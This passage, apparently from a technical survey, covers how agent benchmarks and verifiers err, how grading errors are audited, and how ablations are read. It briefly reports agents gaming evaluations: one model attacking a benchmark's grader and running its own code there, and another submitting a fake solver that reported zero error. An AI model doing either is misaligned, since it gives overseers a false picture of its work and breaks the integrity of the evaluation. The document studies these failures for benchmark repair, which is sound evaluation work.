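*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) tested whether weak models can match a stronger one by retrying until a verifier accepts their answer. It used HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming problems, with the original unit tests as the verifier and much larger test suites as the grader. For some weak models, even the solutions that passed the original tests were correct less often than GPT-4o's first attempts. No number of retries could close that gap, because retrying does not change the accuracy of accepted answers on a given task.

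They also found that the best number of attempts was often below ten, but this depends on how much harm a mistake does. If accepting a wrong solution did four times as much harm as a correct one did good, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models in that comparison. If the harm was great enough, it was best not to try at all. If mistakes do no harm, they give no reason to stop. Most of the effect came from a subset of problems with poor tests, so the limit could be much higher with better tests. The limit disappears with a verifier that never accepts wrong work, such as a proof checker.

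Stroebl and colleagues had reported more false positives from weak models. Iyengar repeated part of this work with 17 models on HumanEval and found that the original tests accepted 31% of the wrong solutions from GPT-4o but only 1.5% of those from Vicuna-7B, a weak model. Both findings can be true because the rates have different denominators. Iyengar's is the share of wrong solutions that pass the tests (*f*), and Stroebl and colleagues' is the share of passing solutions that are wrong.

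Suppose the weak model solves a problem 10% of the time and the strong one 90%, and the tests accept every correct solution. With Iyengar's values of *f*, 12% of the weak model's accepted solutions are wrong, compared with 3% of the strong model's. The strong model makes far fewer mistakes, but the tests accept a larger share of them, so a developer who upgrades the model should measure the verifier's error rates again.

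If a verifier gives scores, adjusting its threshold for each model can stop it from accepting a stronger model's wrong answers more often than a weaker model's. Iyengar compared two Llama models using 19 reward models, which are trained to score answers. At a fixed threshold, 16 of the 19 accepted the stronger model's wrong answers more often. When Iyengar set the thresholds so that 90% of each model's correct answers passed, only 9 did. A test suite that gives only a pass or a fail can't be adjusted this way because it has no threshold.

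More attempts can keep raising the success rate when the verifier rarely accepts wrong answers. On CodeContests, a set of competition programming problems, the public tests seldom accept a wrong program. Iyengar's planning method, which chooses the models and the number of samples for a given budget, reached 2.9% success at the smallest budget and 15.3% at one 64 times as large. This increase fits the formula, but most of the problems remained unsolved.

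### How to read the disagreements

The four counts show how often a verifier is wrong but not why. Finding the causes requires reading cases from every cell, including those where the verifier and grader agree, because both may have missed the same fault. A simple random sample would include too few false rejects. They make up only 20 of TeamBench's 404 disagreements, so a sample of 50 disagreements would contain about two or three. It is better to read all 20 and a random sample from each of the other cells, then weight the findings by the size of each cell.

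The sample should also cover many tasks, since one faulty verifier can produce a large share of the errors. *VerifierBench* (2026) tests whether models can write programs that check agents' work. For each model, between 88% and 96% of false rejects came from programs that rejected every test case for their task, correct or not. An analyst who read 30 false rejects might therefore see only a few broken programs.

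A verifier can be wrong because it lacked evidence or because it failed to use the evidence it had. In TeamBench, a verifier that cannot run code cannot discover a fault that the executor never tested for and that is hard to see in the code. Letting the verifier run tests would address this. But Kim and colleagues also found verifiers that approved work without opening the executor's logs, or that repeated the executor's claim to have finished. These verifiers had evidence and did not use it, so more access alone might not help. Giving the verifier the missing item and asking for a new verdict on the same work can tell the two causes apart. If the verdict is still wrong, the verifier is misjudging or ignoring evidence.

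*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) describes a personal assistant whose saved report gives a user's Amazon spending as $1,147, although the account data the assistant retrieved during the run shows $1,832.48. A verifier that sees only the final report cannot detect the discrepancy. One that also has the trace can detect it only if it looks up both numbers and compares them.

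Sanayei and colleagues built a verifier, Sauron, that must cite a source for each claim and have a separate check confirm it. They tested it on 637 pairs of runs, each with one faulty run and one clean one. Sauron caught 97% of the faults and raised false alarms on 2% of the clean runs. Two competing verifiers did worse even when they received the full trace, which suggests they misjudged or overlooked some of the evidence. The systems differ in other ways, so the comparison does not show which part of Sauron's design explains its better results.

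### Similar scores, opposite errors

A single accuracy score can hide which way a verifier errs. Dücker, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments*, compared programs that judge an agent's work against a list of written criteria. These programs usually act as graders, but a developer could also use one as a verifier inside an agent system. The reference here is human judgment. Their main measure is the F1 score for detecting unmet criteria:

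F1 = 2*R* / (2*R* + false rejects + false accepts),

where *R* is the number of correct rejections. The two kinds of error count equally.

Two of the programs, Archipelago and Agent-as-a-Judge, had similar F1 scores on 396 criteria from personal-assistant tasks, both using Gemini 3 Flash. Archipelago judges a text version of the final files and of what changed, while Agent-as-a-Judge follows a fixed workflow to find and read files. The last two rows of the table apply the accepted-answer formula to their error rates, as if each criterion were a whole task.

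| | Archipelago | Agent-as-a-Judge |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.842 | 0.827 |
| False rejects, of 160 met criteria | 80 | 30 |
| False accepts, of 236 unmet criteria | 6 | 49 |
| Accuracy of accepted answers at *p* = 40% | 93% | 72% |
| Average attempts until acceptance | 4.7 | 2.2 |

Archipelago would suit a system that can make many attempts and must avoid submitting wrong work. But with a single attempt at *p* = 40%, it would let through correct work only 20% of the time, compared with 33% for Agent-as-a-Judge. F1 does not show this trade-off.

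Archipelago's many false rejects may come from missing evidence. Many of the personal-assistant criteria concern what the agent's tools did, such as whether they sent a message, and a text snapshot can leave that out. Archipelago was wrong on 21.8% of criteria for the personal-assistant tasks, compared with 10.3% for investment-banking tasks, which mostly involve documents.

Replacing only the verifier's model can also change which kind of error it tends to make. Dücker and colleagues ran their own verifier, Gandalf, on 2,464 banking criteria with Gemini 3 Flash and with GPT-6.1-Sol. F1 was 0.864 with Gemini 3 Flash and 0.849 with GPT-6.1-Sol, a difference that could be due to chance. But with GPT-6.1-Sol, Gandalf made 92 fewer false accepts and 155 more false rejects. In an agent system that retries after each rejection, the extra rejections would lead to more attempts and a larger bill.

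## When the benchmark's grader is disputed, who is right?

The error rates in the previous section assume the grader is right, but a failing grade can be wrong. In run F of the calendar agent, the grader mistakenly rejected a correct repair. Other failing grades come from broken tasks, which no agent could complete as supplied. The calendar task would have been broken if the benchmark had shipped the library without a package it needs. A grader may also accept only one reading of an ambiguous instruction. If the task had asked for "the number of days from 1 March to 3 March", both two and three would have been defensible answers.

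A passing grade can also be wrong. If the hidden tests had left out the year 1900, run D would have passed despite its leap-year mistake. Such a false accept inflates the score.

Let *s* be the reported pass rate, *r* the share of failing grades that should have been passes, and *a* the share of passing grades that should have been failures. The corrected score is

*s* × (1 − *a*) + (1 − *s*) × *r*.

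With *s* = 50%, *r* = 10% and no false accepts, the corrected score is 55%. If *a* is also 10%, the errors cancel and the corrected score is 50%, although one run in ten has the wrong grade. Anyone studying individual failures would be using those wrong grades.

### Failing grades that were wrong

Computer-use agents operate websites and desktop programs by clicking and typing. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) re-examined 150 public runs that five benchmarks had graded as failures. They hold that a grader should test exactly what the task states, because extra requirements make it reject correct work and missing ones make it accept wrong work.

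| Benchmark | Failing grades checked | Grader wrong | Task broken | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld (desktop software) | 57 | 8 | 2 | 17.5% |
| WebArena (websites) | 23 | 5 | 0 | 21.7% |
| VisualWebArena (websites, with images) | 23 | 3 | 0 | 13.0% |
| WorkArena (office workflows) | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0.0% |
| AssistantBench (questions on the open web) | 23 | 0 | 5 | 21.7% |
| All | 150 | 16 | 7 | 15.3% |

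The 95% interval for the overall figure is 10.4% to 22.0%. The samples for single benchmarks are small, so even WorkArena's zero out of 24 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%.

In one WebArena run, the agent correctly listed the five posts that recommended a single book, but the grader failed it. An agent on AssistantBench hit a search-engine error and then a CAPTCHA. An OSWorld task asked for the battery percentage on a virtual machine that had no battery data.

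Two language models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet, first judged every run from its reasoning, actions and screenshots. They disagreed on the verdict or the type of failure in 74 runs. Two groups of people then labelled those 74 runs and another 30 on which the models agreed. The other 46 labels come from the models alone, so any mistake both models made in them remains uncorrected. Among the 104 runs that people reviewed, which include all the disputed ones, Claude called 7.7% of the failing grades wrong, while one human group called 20.2% wrong.

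The verdicts also depended on whether the judges could see screenshots. When Dong and colleagues removed the screenshots, GPT-5.5 changed 12 verdicts and Claude changed 13. The number of grading errors found fell from 14 to 8 for GPT-5.5 and from 10 to 6 for Claude. An auditor with only text logs would have missed about 40% of the errors that the same model found with screenshots, and would have overestimated the benchmarks' reliability.

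### Half of the tasks on τ-Bench Airline

In τ-Bench Airline, an agent talks to a simulated customer, changes bookings in a database and must follow a written airline policy. Kirgis and colleagues began their audit by searching logs from 13 models for tasks that had a success rate below 5% or on which the more capable agents failed relatively more often. They used these tasks to write a rubric. Two LLM judges then received the prompt, log, submission and expected answer for each case and decided whether the work should have passed. Finally, Kirgis and colleagues checked each task by hand.

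They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine, the expected actions broke the airline's own policy, for example by cancelling a booking that did not qualify. Eight had ambiguous instructions, including one that mentioned a "wasted" certificate without explaining the term. The other eight had database or grading errors, such as a cabin-upgrade tool that changed only the price.

The score is the share of tasks that an agent solves in all five attempts. Averaged over the 13 models, it rose from 20.8% to 40.0% when Kirgis and colleagues excluded the 25 faulty tasks. The exclusion halved the total from 50 tasks to 25, but the number that the average agent reliably solved barely changed, from 10.4 (20.8% of 50) to 10 (40.0% of 25).

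The doubling is weak evidence that the tasks were faulty, because removing any 25 tasks that agents rarely solve would have a similar effect, even if all of them were sound. The manual check is stronger evidence. The 40.0% score covers only the remaining tasks, and agents might do better or worse on repaired versions of the removed ones.

Careful auditors do not fully agree on which tasks are faulty. A team at Amazon independently flagged 24 tasks, 20 of which are also on Kirgis and colleagues' list. GPT-5 flagged 35 tasks, including 12 that the check by hand had cleared, and missed two of the 25 faulty ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 33, including 9 that the check had cleared, and missed one. The models are therefore useful for drawing up a shortlist, but letting them make the final decision would remove many sound tasks.

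### Passing grades that were wrong

Both audits started from runs graded as failures, so they could only find reasons to raise a score. False accepts can be just as common as false rejects. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compared graders for web agents with human labels on two sets of runs by the agent Fara-7B. The grader from the WebVoyager benchmark accepted 45% of the failed runs in the first set and 60% in the second. Another grader, WebJudge, accepted 22% and 40%.

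Rosset and colleagues built a stricter grader, the Universal Verifier. On two labelled sets of runs, it accepted only 1% and 8% of the failed runs, but it also rejected 32% and 31% of the successful ones. It gave Fara-7B a pass rate of 37.9% on WebVoyager's tasks, while the benchmark's own grader gave 74.6%. Because of those wrong rejections, 37.9% isn't the true pass rate either.

Its error rates allow a rough correction. If a grader accepts a share *t* of correct work and a share *f* of wrong work, the true success rate is

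*p* = (*s* − *f*) / (*t* − *f*).

With *s* = 37.9%, the error rates from the first set give 55% and those from the second give 49%. WebVoyager's own grader would have inflated the score by roughly 20 to 26 points, instead of the full 37. This is only an estimate, because the error rates come from other tasks.

When Rosset and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with the stronger GPT-5.2 in WebVoyager's grader, false accepts in the first set fell from 45% to 10%, but false rejects rose from 24% to 44%.

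In the second set, annotators changed 16.6% of their outcome judgments after reading the Universal Verifier's reasoning, nearly always from success to failure. Rosset and colleagues attribute this to annotators noticing failures they had missed. Some annotators may also have deferred to a confidently worded explanation, so an audit should record each annotator's judgment before showing them the grader's.

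### Why scores can change more than rankings

Buchanan, Linderman and Re audited Terminal-Bench 2.0 in *Benchmarks as Software*, using automated checks and an LLM judge, and found defects in 28 of its 89 tasks (31%). They released the repaired tasks as version 2.1 and compared 19 agents on the two versions. Scores rose by up to 12 points, but the order of the agents barely changed (rank correlation 0.958). The defects also made failures look more wasteful than they were. On the changed tasks, 28.8% of the tokens in failed runs went into work that was confirmed as solvable in version 2.1.

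A defect that makes every agent fail a task lowers all scores by the same factor, so it cannot change the ranking. Repairing the task tends to help strong agents at least as much as weak ones, which also preserves the ranking. Rankings change when a defect favours some agents over others.

| | Strong agent | Weak agent |
|---|---|---|
| Sound tasks passed | 49 of 70 | 35 of 70 |
| Score if no agent can pass the faulty tasks | 49% | 35% |
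| Score if the faulty tasks reward breaking the policy | 51% | 55% |
| Score on the sound tasks alone | 70% | 50% |

In the third row, the weak agent breaks the policy and passes 20 of the faulty tasks, while the strong agent passes only 2. This could happen with the policy conflicts in τ-Bench Airline. A test like the one in run F would similarly penalise any model that tends to return decimals.

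A high rank correlation can still hide a large change for one agent. The usual formula is

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)),

where *n* is the number of agents and *d* is the change in each agent's rank. For 19 agents without ties, a correlation of 0.958 means that the squared changes add up to 48. That would allow one agent to move six places while six others each moved by one (36 + 6 = 42). Terminal-Bench 2.0 was a good guide to the general order, but a developer choosing between two neighbouring agents should use the repaired version. Comparing one agent's score on version 2.0 with another's on 2.1 could be off by 12 points.

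### When independent solutions agree against the reference

Many graders compare an agent's work with a reference answer, which may be wrong. One warning sign is that several independent solutions agree with each other but not with the reference.

In *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) used this sign while building ReviveBench, in which agents revive old software or write engineering programs from a specification. They logged 28 defects in their own graders. Of these, 24 rejected correct work and two accepted wrong work. They had first blamed the model in all but one case.

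In one accounting task, three models produced identical foreign-currency figures that differed from the reference, which included a scale factor that the specification never defined. In another task, three models produced identical logs that ran one step ahead of the reference, and the reference conflicted with an example in the specification. The usual test, running the reference program through the grader, could not reveal this mistake because the expected answers came from the same program.

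Agreement between solutions is informative because there are usually many ways to be wrong. Suppose three solutions each have a 50% chance of being wrong, and wrong answers are spread evenly over 100 values. If the solutions are independent, the chance that all three give the same wrong answer is 0.5³ × (1/100)², or about 1 in 80,000. Real models are not independent and can make the same mistake, as the LLM judges in the previous section did.

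Liu and colleagues also found a case where four solutions agreed with each other but not with the reference, and the reference was right. The program that generated the task repaired a self-crossing outline before measuring the shape's area, but the grading program did not repair it. Agreement against the reference is therefore a reason to investigate the whole grading process rather than change the answer by majority vote.

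Another of their checks can be done before any agent runs. They solved every case with the method the specification prescribes and measured the error. The method could not meet four of the tolerances, so an agent that followed the instructions perfectly would have failed.

The false accepts needed different checks. One task asked for a program that simulates fluid flow. An agent wrote a 134-line program that only evaluated formulas printed in the specification instead of simulating the flow. The program reported an error measure of zero, which the grader accepted without checking. After Liu and colleagues renamed one output field, the program received full marks. The three strongest models had written real solvers, but their full marks could not prove it, because a program without a solver could score the same. Liu and colleagues withdrew an earlier claim based on those scores and now recommend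 that graders recalculate figures like the error measure from the submitted work.

### Choosing which grades to check

An audit that concentrates on disagreements between two graders needs the weighting mentioned in the previous section.

MiniWeb, the benchmark in *Back to Basics* (Pham-Dinh, Ishmam and colleagues, 2026), consists of 65 imitation websites and grades every run twice. A program checks the requests that the websites received, and a model judge also looks at the screenshots. A person then labelled 120 of the 3,759 runs without seeing either verdict.

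| Verdicts | All runs | Share of all runs | Runs labelled | Judge right | Program right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 1,235 | 32.9% | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Both fail | 2,256 | 60.0% | 30 | 27 | 27 |
| Only the judge passes | 187 | 5.0% | 36 | 34 | 2 |
| Only the program passes | 81 | 2.2% | 24 | 7 | 19 |

The judge was right on 98 of the 120 labelled runs, or 81.7%. But half of the sample comes from disagreements, which make up only 7% of all runs. To correct for this, the auditor multiplies the judge's accuracy in each row by that row's share of all runs and adds the results:

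32.9 + 54.0 + 4.7 + 0.6 = 92.2%.

The same correction raises the program's accuracy from 65.0% to 88.9%. The published counts in the last row add up to 26 for only 24 runs, so at least one count is wrong. Fixing the error would change either result by at most about 0.2 points because the row has little weight.

Most of the judge's estimated errors come from runs that both graders failed. Three of the 30 labelled runs in this group had actually succeeded, which implies about 226 wrongly failed runs in the full set, almost as many as all 268 disagreements. With only 30 labels, the true number could be from about 80 to 580. Sampling disagreements finds faulty checks efficiently, and this audit found eight tasks with a wrong check or an unnecessary requirement. An auditor who mainly wants to measure the graders' overall accuracy should use more of the labels on runs that both graders failed.

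### Two correct verdicts that disagree

Sometimes two graders disagree and neither is wrong, because they measure different things. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on repairing live software systems. Each run must pass two checks. The outcome check measures whether the service works under continuing traffic after the repair. The safety check restarts the affected service or triggers the fault again to see whether the repair lasts, and confirms that protected data is intact and that the agent changed only what it was allowed to.

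| | Safety check passes | Safety check fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome check passes | 1,139 | 990 | 2,129 |
| Outcome check fails | 246 | 625 | 871 |
| Total | 1,385 | 1,615 | 3,000 |

The outcome and safety checks disagree on 1,236 runs (41%), and both verdicts can be correct when they do. For example, an agent might restore the service with a setting that disappears at the next restart, which passes the outcome check but fails the safety check. Another might make a lasting repair but declare the work finished while a backlog is still slowing the service, which fails the outcome check but passes the safety check.

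The score depends heavily on which check is used. The agents would pass 71% of runs on outcome alone and 46% on safety alone, but they pass only 38% when both are required. Which check the runs tend to fail also depends on the task. In one task, 135 of 150 runs passed only the outcome check, while in another, 91 of 150 passed only the safety check.

Rosset and colleagues make a similar distinction between process and outcome. An agent that finds the right product but has no password for the login page succeeds on process, even though the customer doesn't get the product. On their WebTailBench tasks, GPT-5 scored 63.5% for process and 39.9% for outcome.

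An analyst should write down what each check is meant to establish before calling a disagreement an error. If both verdicts can be true of the same run, the disagreement is evidence about the agent's work. The earlier cross-tabulation of TeamBench's verifier and grader counts errors only to the extent that both judged the same requirements.

### Twelve simple tasks that no agent solved

Disputed grades matter most for tasks that every agent fails, because people tend to treat those tasks as the limit of what agents can do. Among the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, Mehtiyev and Assunção found 55 that all 19 of their agents failed. Twelve of these looked simple. For each, the reference repair changed at most ten lines in one file. Human annotators had estimated that all twelve would take less than an hour each, and four of them less than 15 minutes.

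In all 12 cases, the best agent found the right file, and in 10 it edited that file. Mehtiyev and Assunção compared the agents' repairs with the reference and concluded that the agents lacked domain knowledge and architectural reasoning, meaning an understanding of how distant parts of a program depend on each other. One task concerns the charting library matplotlib, which temporarily doubles a figure's resolution on some high-resolution screens. Saving the figure stores the doubled value, so each round of saving and loading doubles the resolution again.

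An agent could plausibly go wrong there, but differing from the reference doesn't prove that a repair is bad. The reference resets the resolution when the figure is saved, and a repair that resets it when the figure is loaded might work just as well.

The tests may also be at fault. The 12 unsolved tasks averaged 2.42 tests that a repair had to turn from failing to passing, compared with 1.24 for 25 similarly small tasks that every agent solved. More tests could mean a harder problem, or more chances to reject a valid repair. Neither explanation covers all 12 tasks, since three of them had only one such test.

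In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified after progress on it had slowed. OpenAI noted that the best scores had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. The audit covered 138 problems that its model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any issue they raised. The reviewers found material faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required particular implementation details and so rejected working repairs.

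These 82 problems make up about 16% of the benchmark. The 59.4% does not apply to all 500 tasks, because OpenAI selected the ones that o3 found hard.

Tasks that 19 agents failed could easily have been among those 138 audited problems, but the audit's totals do not show whether any of the 12 were. Even if all 12 were included, the totals would not show which ones had bad tests, because about four in ten audited problems had no material fault. To find out, someone would have to compare each task's tests with its description and run the rejected repairs. Until then, weak architectural reasoning is a reasonable hypothesis about these tasks, and bad tests remain a serious alternative.

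### Would better benchmarks make trace reading unnecessary?

Many of the errors in this section were avoidable. A benchmark's developers can confirm before release that a reference solution passes and that an agent that does nothing fails, as Fu and colleagues did for all 20 of their tasks. One could argue that evaluators should put their effort into such checks, which benefit everyone who uses the benchmark, instead of reading thousands of traces afterwards.

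The history of SWE-bench gives little support to that plan. SWE-bench Verified was the improved version, with 500 human-reviewed problems. When OpenAI abandoned it, it recommended SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI's later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro were broken. Epoch AI now labels the older benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page and uses only the 484 tasks it could validate on its own machines.

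Some faults also appear only after release. The websites that AssistantBench depends on can change or start blocking agents. Kirgis and colleagues add that agents keep finding shortcuts that nobody anticipated. In an early version of Incident-Arena, Fu and colleagues left out some of the requirements for submitting work. Claude Opus 5 responded by attacking the grader's part of the system and running its own code there. Fu and colleagues learned what to fix by reading the traces.

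Better benchmarks reduce how many traces evaluators have to read. Once Buchanan and colleagues had repaired the 28 tasks in Terminal-Bench, other evaluators no longer had to discover the same faults themselves. But audits like those of τ-Bench Airline and the computer-use benchmarks relied on traces to find the tasks that needed repair.

A stronger objection is that the people and models who read traces also make mistakes, so their judgement of the grader may be wrong too. GPT-5, for example, raised 12 false alarms on τ-Bench Airline. Kirgis and colleagues reply that looking for one specific behaviour in a finished log is much easier than completing the task. In their procedure, a person also checks each task that the model flags, so the result doesn't depend on those flags being correct. The model can still miss faults, and an auditor can estimate how many by checking a random sample of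 the tasks it cleared.

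## What does removing a component prove?

Even if the grader is right about every run, the calendar agent's developer cannot tell from two scores which part of the new system produced the 60 extra passes. A structural ablation can show this to some extent, because the developer changes one component and reruns the system. How to interpret the result depends on what replaces the component.

### Removal, replacement and placebo

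An ablation can remove a component, replace it with something simpler, or swap in a placebo that keeps the component's calls and its position in the control flow but not its useful content.

| Experiment | In the calendar agent | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | Submit the first repair without running the visible tests | Does the system do worse without the verifier? |
| Replacement | Check only that the repaired file runs without an error | Do the tests help more than a cheaper check would? |
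| Placebo | Run the tests and reject as before, but show the model a fixed sentence instead of the test failures | Does the model use the feedback, or is another attempt enough? |

Testing the verdict's effect requires a separate placebo, in which the verifier accepts and rejects repairs at random but at its usual rate. The resulting drop in score would measure how much the developer's performance depends on selecting the good repairs.

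Removing a component and replacing it can give different impressions of its value. *SCAFFOLD* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a web agent that turns successful runs into reusable routines and then trains its model on those runs. The agent completed 42.7% of the tasks in the WebArena benchmark with this training and 34.7% without it, so the training seems to be worth 8.0 points. Replacing it with ordinary training on the same runs, with each routine written out as single clicks and keystrokes, gave a score of 38.6%. Ordinary training therefore accounts for 3.9 of the 8.0 points, and the routine format accounts for the other 4.1.

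Papers do not always label ablations accurately. *YouRA* (Woo, Lee and Huang, 2026) reports a version of its research agent "without" the permanent record of hypotheses and evidence. That version replaces the record with a short summary at each stage, so the result measures how much better the full record is than a summary.

Placebos are useful when a component adds text, because any extra text might change a model's behaviour. Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026), in *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?*, tested handwritten plans on the retail tasks of τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark. One group of runs received a plan for the task, a second received shuffled words from the shop's policy document, with the same word count and surrounding markers as the plan, and a third received no added text. Over 265 matched pairs, the plans raised the success rate by 7.2 percentage points compared with the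 shuffled text (90% interval 1.2 to 13.4). Runs with the shuffled text scored 1.9 points higher than runs with no added text (interval −3.5 to 7.1).

Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from what the plans said. But shuffled words are unreadable, so this placebo cannot rule out that any coherent advice would have helped. The records also do not show what information the author had when writing the plans. If the author had the expected answers, we can learn little about ordinary planning from the experiment.

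A placebo comparison also needs a group that receives nothing, because a placebo can do harm. In *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling*, Tian, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained an adapter (a small set of extra weights) for Qwen3.5-9B on successful travel-planning runs, and a placebo adapter on the same prompts with the answers shuffled. On 72 tasks not used in training, the unmodified model scored 0.379 out of 1, the real adapter 0.426 and the placebo 0.152. The real adapter beat the placebo by 0.274 but the unmodified model by only 0.047, so most of its lead over the placebo came from the damage done by the shuffled answers.

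Sometimes the effect of removing a component can be measured without new runs. Zhang, Xu and Chen also tested a verifier that reads the last few messages after the agent has finished. It can withhold the result but cannot send it back for another attempt. Ignoring its verdicts on the same 229 runs raises the share that end in a false accept from 21.0% to 57.2%, close to the 58.3% measured in separate runs without the verifier. The calendar agent's developer cannot use this shortcut, because a rejection there changes the rest of the run.

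### Removing one part can break another

Tian and colleagues had an LLM repeatedly rewrite the scaffold of a travel-planning agent, keeping the changes that raised its score. They then removed parts of the final scaffold one at a time. Removing the ledger, which records the state of the task as the agent works, lowered the Qwen3.5-9B agent's score on the 72 held-out tasks from 0.438 to 0.292. The bare model, with none of the scaffold's parts, scored 0.346. If the drop in score measured a part's contribution, the ledger would contribute more (0.146) than the whole scaffold (0.092).

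An exit gate and a mid-run checkpoint depend on the ledger, so removing the ledger disabled them too. Removing either one alone changed the score by less than the noise, which suggests that they explain little of the loss, although nobody tested removing just those two together. In the traces, 61 of the 95 final plans written without the ledger still cited ledger entries that did not exist, presumably because other parts of the scaffold still told the model to use it. If so, the experiment measures the harm done by a partly dismantled scaffold, and a fairer test would also have removed the instructions that mention the ledger.

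In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in a system that writes verifiers for other agents' tasks. The system is an ordinary coding agent with a header that lists the evidence the verifier will receive, a library of domain rules, and nine principles for writing verifiers. They measured the verifiers' agreement with the official verdicts by Cohen's κ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. On τ²-bench, κ was 0.563 for the plain agent and 0.787 for the full system, but only 0.250 for the system without the principles.

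The loss from removing the principles (0.537) is more than twice the gain from all three additions (0.224). Without the principles, the agent wrote more checks and rejected more correct work. The principles therefore help partly by limiting this problem, which the header and the library create. A developer who added only the principles to an agent without the header or the library might gain much less than 0.537.

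### Why the drops do not add up

With two components, A and B, there are four possible systems. Write their scores as Y(AB), Y(A), Y(B) and Y(0), where Y(0) is the system with neither. The drop from removing A is Y(AB) − Y(B), and the drop from removing B is Y(AB) − Y(A). Add the two drops, subtract the total gain Y(AB) − Y(0), and the remainder is

I = Y(AB) − Y(A) − Y(B) + Y(0).

If the interaction between two components is zero, the performance drops from removing each one separately add up to the total gain from having both. If it is positive, each component depends on the other, and the drops add up to more than the total gain.

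The travel-planning agent's ledger has a large positive interaction with its lessons file, which contains advice the LLM distilled from earlier runs.

| Held-out score | With lessons | Without lessons |
|---|---|---|
| With ledger | 0.438 | 0.362 |
| Without ledger | 0.292 | 0.346 |

The two drops are 0.146 and 0.076, which add up to 0.222, while the total gain is 0.092. The interaction is the difference, 0.130. Each score is the mean of four runs, and a single run has a standard deviation of about 0.023, so the interaction has a standard error of about 0.023. This makes the interaction far too large to be run-to-run noise. The four systems also differ in some smaller parts, such as the exit gate, so the 0.130 is not purely an effect of the ledger and the lessons.

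In *SCAFFOLD*, removing five parts of the web agent one at a time lowered the WebArena score by 8.0, 6.3, 4.6, 3.7 and 3.1 points. These drops sum to 25.7 points, but the full system scores only 13.6 points higher than the version labelled as having none of its innovations (42.7% against 29.1%). If each drop were treated as that part's share of the gap, the shares would add up to 189%. The drops also sum to more than the gap on the other two benchmarks, with 24.5 points against 14.8 and 29.3 against 17.7.

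He, Zhang and colleagues conclude that the parts reinforce each other. That is plausible, but the version at 29.1% is SkillWeaver, an earlier system by other researchers, and it has strengths of its own. The drops would add up exactly if a fully stripped SCAFFOLD scored 17.0%. Simple agents built on the same model score between 8.1% and 16.8%, so such a result is quite possible, but only running the stripped version would show whether it happens.

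When two components do the same job, the drops from removing each one separately can also add up to less than the drop from removing both. Suppose retries alone would raise the calendar agent's passes from 400 to 452, the second model alone would raise them to 445, and both together raise them to 460. Removing only the retries loses 15 passes, and removing only the second model loses 8. A developer might conclude that neither does much, delete both, and lose 60 passes.

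Testing every combination of five components takes 2⁵ = 32 versions of the system. Removing each component from the full system and adding each one to the plain system takes only 12, counting the full and plain systems themselves. If a component's effect differs widely between the two tests, it must interact with at least one other component.

### Worse answers or missing answers?

A component can raise a score by helping the system deliver an answer at all. On SWE-bench Verified, Zhang, Bai and colleagues compared the verdicts of generated verifiers with the official ones on 435 candidate repairs, counting a missing verdict as an error.

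| | Full system | Without the evidence header |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement (κ), missing verdicts counted as errors | 0.741 | 0.579 |
| Missing verdicts | 15 | 46 |
| Agreement (κ) on delivered verdicts | 0.807 | 0.779 |

The header mainly increased the number of verifiers that worked. The 0.028 fall in agreement on delivered verdicts may be run-to-run variation, since another run of the full system scored 0.720 instead of 0.741 on the first measure. The delivered verdicts also cover different sets of repairs in the two columns (420 and 389). If the missing repairs tend to be hard cases, the agreement of 0.779 is too high.

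Tian and colleagues split their scores in a way that makes this visible. An undelivered plan scores zero, so the overall score is *r* × *q*, where *r* is the share of tasks with a delivered plan and *q* is the average quality of those plans. When *r* changes to *r*′ and *q* to *q*′, the score changes by

*q* × (*r*′ − *r*) + *r*′ × (*q*′ − *q*).

For the smaller model Qwen3.5-4B, the rewritten scaffold raised delivery from 59% to 88% and the average quality of delivered plans from 0.266 to 0.332. Delivery accounts for 0.077 of the gain in overall score and quality for 0.058. Much of the rise in quality probably comes from a change in which tasks have a plan. When Tian and colleagues compared only tasks for which both the bare model and the full scaffold delivered a plan, the full scaffold's plans were better by only 0.011 on the development tasks and 0.022 on the held-out ones.

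### Too few runs to rank the parts

The research agent YouRA carries out machine-learning projects and writes them up as papers. Four LLM judges score the papers from 1 to 10. Woo, Lee and Huang removed or replaced four of YouRA's components and tested each change with three Claude models on ten tasks, which gives 30 matched comparisons per component.

| Drop in overall score | Sonnet 4.5 | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Average |
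|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent record (replaced by summaries) | 1.32 | 0.95 | 1.12 | 1.13 |
| Independent controller | 1.82 | 0.35 | 1.20 | 1.12 |
| Tool access | 1.37 | 0.63 | 1.40 | 1.13 |
| Reflection on failures | 1.12 | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0.87 |

They tested each drop with a sign-flip permutation test. If removing a component had no effect, each of its 30 score differences would be equally likely to be positive or negative. The test flips the signs at random many times and counts how often the average is at least as large as the observed one. All four drops were statistically significant, even after a correction for testing several components.

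Woo and colleagues found no reliable differences between the drops, and the table shows why. Removing the controller did the most damage with Sonnet 4.5 and the least with Sonnet 4.6. Averaged over the models, three of the drops are within 0.01 of each other. Researchers who tested only Sonnet 4.5 could easily have concluded that the controller was the most important component.

Ranking components by their effect takes much more data than detecting that each one has an effect. Comparing two drops amounts to comparing the two reduced systems' scores, because the full system's score cancels out. The differences to detect here are at most 0.27, whereas the drops themselves are around 1.

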